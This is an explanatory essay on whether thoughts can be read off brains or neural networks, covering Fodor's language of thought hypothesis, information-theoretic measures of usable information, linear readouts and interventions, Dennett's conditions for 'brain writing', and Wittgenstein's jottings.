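# Reading thoughts off a physical system: the language of thought, the copy theory and the limits of decoding

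## What it means to read a representation

A mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. Someone who sees a cab coming can step out of its way or hail it. Cognitive scientists usually explain this by saying that a state of the person's brain stands for the cab and guides what they do next. If such states are physical, it seems that an outsider could work out what they stand for by examining the brain closely enough. Philosophers argued over whether this makes sense long before anyone could try it. Neuroscientists now produce sentences from brain scans, and AI researchers do the same with the inner workings of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots.

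Whether decoding a physical system counts as reading its thoughts depends partly on the physical form of representations. Some philosophers hold that thoughts are sentences in an inner language, others that they are more like pictures, maps or models. It also depends on what we require of a reading. A state can contain information that nobody could extract, and the system itself may never use the information that an outsider does extract.

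### Vehicle, content and format

Suppose it is five degrees below zero in Oslo. A thermometer on a balcony there shows this by the height of a column of alcohol. A weather map shows it by a patch of dark blue in the right place. A note on a kitchen table reads "It is minus five in Oslo". All three have the same content, which is what is represented. The vehicle is the physical state that represents it, which is a column of alcohol in the thermometer and ink on paper in the map and the note. The format is the way a vehicle carries its content. It differs even between the map and the note, because the map uses colour and position while the note uses words and grammar.

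The format of a vehicle limits what one can do with it. Adding "not" to the note turns it into a denial. No change to the map does this, because a map that doesn't show Oslo at minus five must show another temperature there or none. But colouring in both Oslo and Bergen on the map also records which city is colder and which is further west. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on the language of thought gives another example of the difference. One can remove the word "red" from the phrase "a red dog", but in a picture of a red dog the same patch shows both the colour and the dog.

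Map-like representations make trouble for decoders, procedures that take a physical state and output a statement of what it encodes. The philosopher David Lewis, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, pointed out that no snippet of a map is just the right size to express one truth and no smaller one. If belief is map-like, Lewis thought, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". A sentence extracted from a map-like brain may well be true to the map, but the division into sentences comes from the decoder.

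### The language of thought hypothesis

The language of thought hypothesis is a claim about the format of thought, namely that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols, often called Mentalese, with word-like parts and a grammar. William of Ockham worked out a version around 1323, and the American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea in his 1975 book *The Language of Thought*. The modern version has several components, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that one can accept some without the others.

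According to one component of the language of thought hypothesis, to believe that whales are mammals is to stand in a certain relation to an inner symbol that means that whales are mammals. Hoping that they are involves a different relation to the same symbol. Philosophers use the terms "belief box" and "desire box" as placeholders for the different jobs a symbol can do, such as serving as a premise or prompting an action.

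Another component is that complex symbols consist of simpler ones, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. Fodor meant "part" literally. Whenever the symbol for "whales are mammals" occurs in someone's head, so does a symbol for whales. Many philosophers think that *what* one believes has structure, but Fodor also claims that the physical event of believing it does, which gives anyone trying to read the belief a physical structure to look for.

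Fodor also claimed that thinking operates on the form of symbols and not on their meaning. A rule that takes the first half of any symbol of the form "P and Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are about. Logicians can choose such rules so that true premises always lead to true conclusions, and engineers can build machines that follow them. For Fodor, this explained how a physical thing could be rational. Some people who believe in Mentalese disagree with him and think that the meanings of symbols also affect how the mind processes them.

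Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but presumably had no symbol to that effect in their heads until somebody raised the subject. Fodor therefore limited the language of thought hypothesis to thoughts that actually cause something, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". This matters for mind-reading because, even on the most literal version of the hypothesis, a complete list of the sentences in someone's head would leave out much of what that person believes.

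### The case for it

Fodor argued in 1975 that psychology already assumed an inner language. He held that the only "remotely plausible" models of perception, decision-making and language comprehension were computational, and that computation requires a medium of representation. For instance, a model on which the visual system infers an object's size and shape from the light on the retina needs a medium for expressing the premises and the conclusion. Fodor reasoned that this medium must be linguistic and that, since remotely plausible theories are better than none, psychologists were "provisionally committed" to a language of thought. The argument depends most on the step from "a medium" to "a linguistic medium", which looked safer in 1975 than it did a decade later, when psychologists had connectionist models of cognition with no obvious sentences in them.

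Two further arguments start from thought itself. The first, the argument from productivity, is that people can think indefinitely many different thoughts (about John's daughter, John's daughter's daughter, and so on) with a finite brain. A system with a stock of words and rules for combining them can produce indefinitely many messages, while a traffic light is limited to its three signals. But nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so a sceptic can treat the unlimited capacity as a convenient idealisation that needs no explaining.

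The argument from systematicity does not assume that we can think infinitely many thoughts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts are sentences made of the same three words, but it would be a coincidence if each thought were unstructured. This seems to be a good argument that thoughts have some kind of structure, but it is less clearly an argument that they are sentences, because maps are systematic too. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson observed that a map showing Boston north of New York has all the elements needed to show New York north of Boston.

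The leading current defence concedes the point about maps. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, drop the old boast that the hypothesis is the only game in town, and allow that minds also use images, maps and much else. They define a language of thought by a cluster of six properties:

- Its symbols have discrete constituents, which one can remove singly, like "red" in "a red dog".
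- Roles are independent of what fills them, so that "John" is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved.
- Predicates apply to arguments to give something true or false.
- There are logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- The symbols feed automatically into inferences of many kinds, without help from spoken language.
- They can have abstract content, for example *bottle* with no particular shape or colour.

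A format could have some of these properties without the others. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that they occur together in perception, in infants and animals, and in quick intuitive judgement. They argue that this would be surprising unless the underlying format were language-like.

Experiments with cups test whether children and animals think with "or" and "not". In the simple version, a reward is hidden in one of two cups, the experimenter shows that one is empty, and the child or animal picks the other. That choice could come from the inference "A or B; not A; so B", but it could also come from just avoiding empty cups. So psychologists moved to four cups in two pairs, with one reward in each pair. After seeing that one cup is empty, a child who reasons logically should choose its partner, which must hold a reward, over the other two, which each have even odds. Success would be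 decent evidence for "or" and "not" in the child's thought, but it would not show where in the brain to find them.

The newest challenge comes from evidence about the brain. In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, Piccinini (2025) argues that any inner language needs hardware that can process it, and that enough is now known about neurons to rule out Fodor's version, with its digital symbols and computer-like architecture. Piccinini's alternative is more modest. Some neural representations mirror some of the structure of natural language, but they encode information nondigitally, and the brain's operations on them respond to many features besides grammar. Language models add another complication, since *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that they match how people learn logical rules better than symbolic models do.

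The rival copy theory holds that a representation stands for a thing by resembling it or reproducing its structure, much as wax, in Aristotle's comparison, takes the imprint of a signet ring. A reader would then need to match the layout of the inner state to the layout of the world, and could perhaps do without a codebook. However, the theory faces old objections about what a copy alone can mean.

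### Why an inner language need not be legible

Even if Fodor was entirely right, it would not follow that anyone could read a thought off a brain. Sentences can exist as ink, grooves in stone or the positions of switches, and the hypothesis does not specify which physical differences in a brain matter. The thinker cannot help identify them, because Mentalese is not open to introspection and is distinct from the words that run through people's heads.

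The deeper difficulty is telling when two physical events are instances of the same symbol. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one in the current literature decides this by the kind of neural state involved. The usual view is that two events count as the same symbol if they play the same role in the thinker's processing, so one symbol can have many physical forms. Similarly, the capital letter A is 01000001 in the ASCII computer code and 11000001 in EBCDIC, an older IBM code. In Latin-1, 11000001 is an accented Á. Someone who had only the bits, and did not know how the machine used them, could not tell which letter they represented.

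Fodor came to think that a Mentalese word has an arbitrary connection with what it stands for, as the English word "cat" does, and most theorists agree. So a symbol's shape gives no clue to its content. Theorists also disagree about how much of a symbol's role counts in identifying it. Susan Schneider holds that all of it does. Since no two people process their thoughts exactly alike, it then seems that no two people share a mental language, and that a codebook compiled from one brain would be useless for another. Schneider thinks this worry about sharing is misdirected, but it is a practical problem for anyone trying to decode thoughts.

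Anyone who claims that thoughts are legible must therefore also claim that inner symbols have physical forms stable and separate enough for an investigator to find them, sort them by role and work out what they mean. Daniel Dennett tried to specify what this would require in his conditions for "brain writing". Piccinini's view makes the claim harder to defend, because he expects the content of some large-scale neural patterns to resist division into parts that an outsider could interpret.

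### Carried, usable and used information

Information theory gives a more exact way to separate what is in a state from what someone can get out of it. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before one looks at X, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Information that X *carries* about Y, in this sense, is simply a matter of statistical dependence.

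Suppose a message M is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so that H(M) is 1 bit. The sender encrypts it with a fixed key that flips every bit, and transmits the result, C. C determines M, so H(M|C) is 0 and C carries 1 − 0 = 1 bit about M, the maximum possible. An eavesdropper without the key can only take C at face value, with more or less confidence, or ignore it. Taking C at face value always gives the wrong answer, so the best policy is to ignore it. That leaves the eavesdropper with the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the *usable* information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

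This works only if the key stays fixed. If the sender tosses a coin for a new key each time, C alone carries no information about M, because M is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever C is. Recovering M then requires both C and the key.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the idea into a general measure. They keep the formula above but replace each uncertainty with the lowest that any reader in a given family V can achieve. The measure reduces to ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. Otherwise the result depends on V, so the usable information in a state is defined only relative to a family of readers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a related point about randomness. The output of a strong pseudorandom generator has a simple cause, but it looks like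 noise to any observer with realistic computing power and no access to the secret seed.

Computation can create usable information, although it can never add to the information a signal carries. Decrypting a message does this, and the visual system plausibly does too. The signals that leave the retina carry information about the identity of the object in view, but a simple decoder could read it only after much further processing.

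The toy cipher also shows what a trained decoder brings with it. A few examples of C paired with the true M would give the key away. Researchers who train a decoder on brain scans or network states labelled with the right answers are supplying examples of just this kind. When the decoder succeeds, the information was there and was usable by that decoder after that training. Whether the brain or network has anything equivalent to the key is a separate matter. (Good ciphers do not yield so easily. With RSA, a standard encryption method, anyone with the public key can produce as many pairs as they like and still not read the next message.)

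Information is *used* when the system's own later processing depends on it. A tree's growth rings carry information about its age, and any forester can use them, but nothing in the tree reads them, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes in its entry on mental representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar distinction to sort research on representation into levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. At Level 2, the information must be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that something could plausibly use. At Level 3, the system must actually use it.

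Level 1 cannot account for errors. People wearing prism glasses, which shift or flip the scene, reach for things on the wrong side. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are, yet it carries just as much information about location as before. Level 2 can account for errors by comparing the state with a task it is supposed to serve, but the researcher has to choose the task and the decoder. A failed decoding is also hard to interpret, since the information might be present in another format or on a finer scale than the instrument can detect.

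The standard test for Level 3 is an intervention, in which researchers change the state and see whether behaviour changes as the reading predicts. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about motion. Interfering with one visual area, MT, alters the monkey's decisions, which is a large part of why neuroscientists say that MT represents motion. But an effect on behaviour does not establish what a state means, or even that it means anything, since a stroke can also change behaviour. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, drives its strikes at prey, and they still argue over whether the signal there means "frog food" or something like "small moving object".

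Baker and colleagues insist that Level 3 is not better than the others, and for many purposes they are surely right. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound has stored something that will matter only once they learn the language, and a test for present use would miss it. But the hypothesis that thoughts are inner sentences is about states that cause other thoughts and actions, so evidence that stops at Level 2 cannot establish that a decoder has found such a state. Researchers may be aware of this gap. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some said they think about representation at a higher level than they publish at, and nobody said the reverse.

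### Networks, readouts and interventions

Artificial neural networks are easier to test than brains because researchers can record and alter every number inside them. A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. In a language model, the input is text cut into words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each piece that might come next. Each piece of the input has an activation at every layer, often thousands of numbers long.

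A linear readout is about the simplest decoder there is. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a layer's activation is (0.2, 1.5, −0.7), and a readout meant to detect French text has weights (1, 2, 0) and a threshold of 2. The total is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0 = 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the readout classifies the text as French. Researchers find the weights by training the readout on labelled examples. They like linear readouts partly because such a simple decoder can compute little itself. A unit in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum, so the network can probably extract what a linear readout can.

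The cipher shows a limit of linear readouts. A layer's activation might be just two numbers, the encrypted bit and a key that varies. The message is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. No linear readout gets all four combinations right, because if either number alone pushes the total over the threshold, both together push it higher still, when the answer should be 0. A second layer could have two units, one giving the sum of the two numbers and the other giving 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the second unit from the first is a linear readout that gives the message every time, even though the new layer adds no information.

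None of this shows that the network uses the information the readout extracts. To test that, a researcher would intervene, say by changing the 1.5 in the French example to 0.1 and letting the remaining layers run. The readout's total drops to 0.4 and its answer flips, but this follows from the readout's own arithmetic. The test is whether the network stops continuing the text in French. If the later layers give that number a weight of zero, the output won't change, however accurate the readout is.

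## Dennett's brain writing: conditions for reading beliefs from a brain

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in 1975 what a brain would have to be like for a scientist to read beliefs off it. One of his examples is an art critic called Sam, who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and be acting out of loyalty, or his love for his son may make him think they are good. His past behaviour fits both explanations, and his future behaviour will too, because if he is pretending, he will presumably never admit it.

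Most people feel that there is a fact of the matter about what Sam believes. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975, reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1978), Dennett describes how a scientist might hope to find it. Much of what Sam believes is obvious from what he says and does. The scientist would record the brain state that goes with each of these obvious beliefs and use the pairs as a Rosetta Stone to work out the code in which Sam's brain stores beliefs. They could then look up what his brain has stored about the paintings. Dennett calls sentences in such a code "brain writing". He found the idea tempting but suspected that it was incoherent.

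On Dennett's reading of her book *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe seems to have thought that a person's beliefs and intentions are whatever they must be to make sense of that person's actions and experiences. On this view, facts about neurons have no bearing on them. This is often plausible. Jack Ruby shot Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's accused assassin, in front of television cameras in 1963. Suppose Ruby had told the court that he didn't know the gun was loaded, and a neurologist had offered evidence that he was telling the truth. Given what everyone knew about Ruby, it is hard to see what could make us believe the neurologist. But Sam's biography fits both stories, and on Anscombe's view no other evidence could decide between them.

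Why expect the brain to hold a legible record of beliefs, when nobody expects the stomach lining to hold one of past meals? Dennett takes the beginnings of an answer from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Harman argued that because people act on their beliefs and desires, a good psychological theory will include states that function as beliefs and desires and represent what they represent. He added that wherever there is representation there is a system of representation, and that we may identify this system with the inner language in which a person thinks. If we do, the claim that an inner language exists is trivial.

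Dennett accepts the claim about inner states, but he doubts that all representations belong to systems, or that every such system is enough like a language for it to be useful to call it one. Weather maps, for example, form a system but contain no sentences. Even a real inner language would not help Sam's scientist if no outsider could decipher it.

### Six conditions

Dennett gives six conditions that separate a serious brain-writing hypothesis from an empty one. For example, the claim that the brain writes each belief in a different language is empty, because it amounts to saying that there is no brain writing.

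First, the code needs a generative grammar: a finite vocabulary and rules for building sentences from it. Suppose the scientist has decoded Sam's beliefs that his son is tall, that his son painted the picture over the fireplace, and that the picture in the dentist's waiting room is bad. A grammar would let the scientist recognise a new sentence, such as "The picture my son painted is bad", instead of only the beliefs Sam has already acknowledged. A code without a grammar can still carry information (Dennett's example is an arbitrary assignment of numbers to patterns of light bulbs), but nobody could work out the rest of it from the known part.

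Differences in grammar must also correspond to physical differences in the brain. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so something physical has to mark who bites whom, though it need not resemble order on a page. Dennett suggests that the brain might distinguish words by their location and mark their order by electric potential. The two sentences could then involve the same three places, but with the highest potential in a different place for each. Instances of the same word can also differ physically, as long as they come in a finite number of physical sorts.

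Some instrument must be able to detect these differences. Dennett had in mind frequency filters, litmus papers and simple combinations of these. Given the neuroscience of the time, he thought it quite plausible that the brain's symbols were too diffuse for any such detector, so that brain writing would exist but be illegible. He regarded this as a humdrum, practical obstacle. Technology has reduced it more than the other obstacles, because a trained decoder can detect a pattern spread over thousands of measurements.

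The decoded sentences have to fit the person's biography; that is, they must mostly agree with common knowledge and with what the person evidently believes and wants. Otherwise the scientist has found only a curiosity, like the Lord's Prayer spelled out in freckles on a man's back. Dennett's more realistic example is a code in the brain that gives the tension of the eye muscles, the direction of the eyeball and the curvature of the lens. The code might be accurate and very useful to a vision scientist, but people don't ordinarily have beliefs about the curvature of their lenses, so it would not be a record of beliefs. The condition lets Anscombe reject translations that make nonsense of someone's life, but it can't settle Sam's case because both translations meet it.

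The brain must also have a mechanism that reads the writing and connects it to action. If scientists found the cortex covered in sentences that matched everything a man evidently believed, they would be sure the match was no coincidence. But Dennett thinks that until they knew what in the brain used the sentences, they would be like a clairvoyant who predicts what people will say with uncanny accuracy but whom no court would accept as an authority on what those people believe.

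A 1969 review of neural coding, which Dennett cites, describes nerve signals that accurately encode the position of the locust's wings. When experimenters blocked the signals and substituted random input, the insect's flight rhythm and flying ability did not suffer. So the signals carry information that scientists can use but the locust apparently doesn't, though it might use them for something the experiment did not measure. The experiment is a good example of the intervention test. Anyone who had only recorded the signals would probably have concluded that the locust was keeping track of its wings.

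Finally, the belief store must be mostly consistent. Suppose the scientist's translation manual yields "My brother is an only child". If the subject refuses to assert this, the manual is wrong. If he asserts it, along with many other absurdities, the scientist has found a pathology, something like a tumour that makes a person assent to sentences. Dennett allows for some inconsistency but declines to say how much, because he thinks rationality is a norm that believers meet imperfectly. In another chapter of *Brainstorms*, he compares setting a fixed allowance for error to allowing three illegal moves in a game of chess because poor players make about that many.

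People sometimes hold beliefs that contradict each other, and a scientist who follows this last condition, correcting the manual whenever it yields a contradiction, will never find them. Dennett's check is to ask the subject. That works for open beliefs but not for hidden ones, which by definition the subject won't confirm.

### Wiring in a brother

Someone who can read brain writing should also be able to write it. So Dennett imagines a scientist who can do any rewiring, however delicate. The scientist writes the false sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of a man called Tom. When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name.

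Tom might be baffled, because no name, face or childhood memory of a brother comes to mind and he remembers being an only child. He then takes back what he said, so the conviction disappears as soon as he examines it. Or he might insist that he has a brother and cheerfully add that he is an only child, in which case he is no longer rational enough for us to say that he believes he has a brother. Dennett concludes that, either way, the scientist has not wired in a belief.

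A fuller version in *Brainstorms* adds a Tom who answers "Sam" without hesitation and tells stories about growing up with him. This Tom does believe that he has a brother, but the scientist had to give him many other false beliefs and remove some true ones. Joan Straumanis pointed out to Dennett that, according to some experimental evidence, a person might instead unconsciously make up a web of beliefs around the inserted one, as an oyster makes a pearl around a piece of grit. In a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, Dennett has the patient make up a brother called Alfonso, who drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children.

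Dennett takes all this to show that one can add a belief only by adding many others that cohere with it, perhaps "indefinitely many", though he puts a question mark after that phrase. In the essay he says that it doesn't show brain writing to be impossible. In the later talk he goes further and concludes that beliefs come in systems and that any theory that treats them as separate items is a "non-starter".

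The bolder conclusion does not follow from the story. A defender of Fodor can say that the sentence really was in Tom's belief box. It caused him to answer his friend's question, and then he gave it up because it conflicted with his other beliefs. People often lose beliefs this way. Someone who is sure that the keys are on the table stops believing it when they see that the table is empty, and we don't say that they never believed it. In the fuller version, Dennett himself calls Tom's state an "induced belief" and writes that it can last only a moment once Tom uncovers it.

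The example also suits Dennett's purpose unusually well, because people normally know a brother's name and face and remember growing up with him. If Tom's mother had instead left him a letter confessing that he had an older brother in Cleveland, he could believe it without knowing the brother's name. He would have some supporting beliefs about the letter and his mother, but no false memories of a shared childhood. And if the scientist had written in the date of an obscure battle, Tom could explain in most conversations how he knew it by saying "I must have read it somewhere."

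So the number of beliefs that must be inserted together depends on which belief is being inserted and how much the brain can infer for itself. Dennett is surely right, though, that getting someone to produce a sentence is weak evidence that their beliefs have changed. It is also necessary to ask follow-up questions, as researchers now do when they insert false beliefs into AI models.

### Too many beliefs to store

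Even if a theory of brain writing meets all six conditions, the writing has to fit in the brain. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, estimated in the 1960s that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. The brain could plausibly hold a million sentences. But Dennett thinks Minsky's figure is much too low because it leaves out everything too obvious to mention, such as that New York is not on the moon, that salt is not green, and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. Anybody could list more than a thousand such truths about salt, and could do the same for thousands of other subjects. With arithmetic included, a person's beliefs seem to be infinite in number, and infinitely many sentences could not fit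 in a skull, however small the writing.

The natural answer is that the brain stores a core of sentences and works out the rest as needed. A belief is explicit if it has its own stored sentence, and derived if the person would infer it from other stored sentences. Fodor restricts his theory to thoughts that actually cause something, which has a similar effect, since a belief about salt and elephants then needs no symbol until somebody uses it.

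This deals with the problem of space, but it leaves open which sentences are in the core. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Tacit Belief, and raises it against Fodor and his successor Eric Mandelbaum in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from his paper *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023). Any state of affairs can be represented in a huge number of ways that mean roughly the same thing. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge might have a sentence for exactly that, or for "The fridge has beer in it", or for "There are some bottles of beer in the fridge", or for several of these at once. We can't tell which from ordinary talk about beliefs. A decoder that outputs "There is beer in the fridge" has therefore found that the person takes there to be beer in the fridge, but it has also picked one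 wording out of many, and that wording may come from the decoder rather than the brain.

Schwitzgebel thinks we should give up the idea that believing something requires a stored representation of it. On his view, dispositionalism, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act, think and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. This view commits him to almost nothing about how the brain is organised. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defend stored representations and point out that people store beliefs in a variety of formats. If some are more like maps or images than sentences, the question of which sentence the brain has stored need not have an answer. Their reply is a reasonable defence of stored beliefs, but it doesn't rescue brain writing, at least as a general account of them.

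### Who reads the library?

The mechanism that derives new beliefs from the core also faces a possible regress. Suppose the core contains "All cats are black" and "My cat is brown". To detect the conflict, the mechanism needs the information that what is black is not brown, and it needs a way to select that piece of information from a hundred thousand. If it relies on its own library of sentences to make the selection, it will need a second mechanism to retrieve the right sentences from that library, and the second will need a third for the same reason.

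Dennett compares this with Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The tortoise accepts two premises but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the other two are true then so is the conclusion. The tortoise agrees, lets Achilles write it down, and still won't accept the conclusion. He can keep this up forever, because drawing a conclusion is something he has to do, and he can accept every premise Achilles writes down without doing it.

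According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor answers by distinguishing symbols from the rules for processing them. A machine that turns "P and Q" into "P" doesn't need a sentence telling it to do so, because the rule can be built into the way it works. Most people reason in accordance with rules of logic they have never stated even to themselves, and the theory requires a written rule only when someone consults one.

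This stops the regress, but it also means accepting Dennett's point that writing is "a dependent form of information storage" and that the brain must store at least some of its information in another way. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what we call belief is unwritten. Dennett gives a well-known example in his review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. He once heard the designer of a chess program complain about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, since an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from many computations about other things.

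Defenders of Fodor reply that the program never consults such a rule and so does not need to represent it. This seems right as a defence of the theory, but it is discouraging for anyone who hoped to learn about a mind by reading it, because the fact most useful to an opponent is not written down anywhere. One could still discover it by analysing how the program works, or by playing against it.

People seem to have plenty of information of this kind. A child who can add may always behave as if the order of the numbers makes no difference, yet be unable to understand that principle when someone states it. A driver on a familiar road suddenly notices that something has changed, because somebody has painted a house's shutters. The driver must have had information about how the shutters used to look, but may be unable to say what it was. In a 1978 postscript to the essay, Dennett wrote that data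 structures made only of sentences had since turned out to be too weak to model the mind's basic representations.

### Beliefs and passing judgments

Dennett thinks brain writing might suit some part of the mind. Facts that we learn in words are an obvious candidate. Only a language user could learn, for example, that Thanksgiving is always on a Thursday. But people can store a sentence without believing it. A character in Chekhov's *Three Sisters* reads in a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev, and the sentence stuck in Dennett's mind. If someone offered him a thousand dollars to say where Balzac was married, he would say Berditchev, but he wouldn't call it one of his beliefs. He also imagines a Loyalty Commissar who asks a brain scientist whether a man is a true patriot, and the scientist finds the Pledge of Allegiance written in the man's brain. Presumably the scientist would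 find it in anyone who had recited it at school, whether or not they were patriots.

Many beliefs, however, don't seem to be in words. In the shell game, a trickster shuffles three shells with a pea under one of them. An attentive onlooker always has a belief about where the pea is, but it is hard to believe that the onlooker's brain keeps writing "Now it's left" and "Now it's centre" and rubbing them out. If someone asks, the onlooker may have to work a little to put the belief into words, and the words may be more definite than the belief was.

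The thought that comes to mind at that point is a judgment. It occurs at a particular moment and consists of definite words, whether or not the person says them aloud. Judgments look much better suited to brain writing than beliefs do. They have grammatical parts, and they are unambiguous to the person who makes them. Someone who thinks that our mothers bore us knows whether the thought is about birth or boredom. Judgments also come one at a time, so the brain can form each sentence as it is needed and doesn't need space to store them all.

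Suppose the scientist learns to read Sam's judgments, and that Sam's last one, on his deathbed, is that he fathered a great artist. Dennett thinks this would still not tell us what Sam believed, because Sam might have been deceiving himself. People are authorities on what they are judging and on whether they are sincere when they say it, but not on whether their judgments match their beliefs. Someone can sincerely judge that a man is innocent while believing him guilty. In a later chapter of *Brainstorms*, Dennett calls the result of a judgment an "opinion" and compares forming one to betting on the truth of a sentence. He thinks animals have beliefs but no opinions, and so cannot deceive themselves.

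The gap between judgment and belief also undermines the Rosetta Stone. The scientist learns the code from Sam's open beliefs, where what Sam believes, what he judges and what he would say all agree. A decoder that tracks any one of the three will get every answer right in these cases. The three differ only in cases like the paintings, where the scientist has no known answer to check the decoder against. So even a decoder that has been right every time it was checked might be tracking what Sam judges rather than what he believes.

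Fodor's principle that a belief can cause something only if it has an explicit symbol suggests a way to tell whether Sam's praise is sincere. If Sam thinks the paintings are bad, he has to hide that belief. On Fodor's view, a symbol with that content then helps produce his praise, whereas no such symbol is at work if he is sincere. A scientist could look for this difference even if Sam behaves the same way in both cases.

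Dennett's review of Fodor implies that such differences need not matter to what someone believes. He imagines a woman called Mary and two robots. Ruth's inner processes copy Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally runs an equivalent program that does its computing differently. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, but we can predict what Sally will do just as well by attributing Mary's beliefs to her, and Dennett thinks that is enough to say she has them. A scientist who had learned Mary's code could read Ruth but not Sally. Dennett's conclusion about Sally is plausible for everyday beliefs such as that snow is white, but in Sam's case many readers will feel that the route was what they wanted to know about.

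There may also be no fact about which belief Sam had. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely judge that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if their own were superior. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. Sam could be like this, half taken in by his own praise. Dennett suggests something similar when he asks whether we are so sure that Sam had one belief and not the other, if either explains everything he did.

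This challenges the intuition that made brain writing attractive, but Dennett says early in the essay that he has no proof that the hypothesis is incoherent, only a series of difficulties that seem to him insuperable. By the end he thinks the answer depends on whether a brain can work without any system of representation that an outsider could learn, and he doesn't see how to settle that until we know much more about what it is for a system to use a representation. If a brain can do without one, scientists can translate its states only one at a time, by working out what each contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Where two translations predict the same behaviour, as they do for Sam, Dennett concludes that the content is indeterminate.

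## Wittgenstein's jottings: a record without a code

Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who can memorise a text only if he has a pencil and paper. While Wittgenstein recites the text, the man makes marks. Later he follows the marks with his eyes and repeats the text. If someone alters or destroys some of the marks, he gets stuck, becomes unsure of the words or can't find them at all. Yet the marks are not writing, because no rules connect them with the words. Wittgenstein says the marks do not contain the text, and asks why our nervous system should contain the texts we remember.

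Wittgenstein wrote the story in the late 1940s, together with several more radical remarks. It is remark 612 of *Zettel* ("slips of paper"), which his editors published in 1967, sixteen years after his death. The more radical remarks come just before it in the book and also appear in his *Remarks on the Philosophy of Psychology*. In English the marks in the story are usually called "jottings".

In remark 608, Wittgenstein finds it very natural to suppose that no brain process corresponds to thinking, in which case "it would be impossible to read off thought-processes from brain-processes". He assumes that when he talks or writes, a system of impulses goes out from his brain and corresponds to his words, but he sees no reason why this order should continue further in. Perhaps it arises "out of chaos". He compares this with a plant whose seeds always produce the same kind of plant, although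 nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. Nobody could tell what such a seed will become by examining it without knowing its history.

In remark 610 Wittgenstein recognises a man he saw years ago and remembers his name. He asks why his nervous system must have stored anything in the meantime. He adds that if this upsets our concepts of causality, "it is high time they were upset".

The jottings are much easier to accept than the seed example. If nothing in a seed made a difference to the plant, we would have to give up the idea that what a thing does depends on what it is like inside. The jottings don't spell anything, but they have an ordinary effect on what the man says, which anyone could demonstrate by erasing some of them.

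Wittgenstein made a similar point in a lecture quoted in *Wittgenstein and the Memory Debate* (Moyal-Sharrock, 2009). He supposed that hearing "God Save the King" changes a certain part of the brain, and that destroying this part prevents someone from remembering the occasion. He said that we would still have no reason to think the change represents "God Save the King" better than "Rule Britannia". He is right that the change need not resemble either tune. But if damage in one place removed the memory of the first song, and damage in another place removed the memory of the second, an experimenter would have good reason to pair each place with its song, even if neither place resembled the music.

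### How radical is the seed?

Real seeds are a poor example of what Wittgenstein had in mind. Anyone who soaks and splits a bean can see a small root and a pair of folded leaves. Seeds also contain DNA, and between 1961 and 1966 biologists worked out how its sequence specifies proteins. Biologists can now identify a plant from a fragment of its seed.

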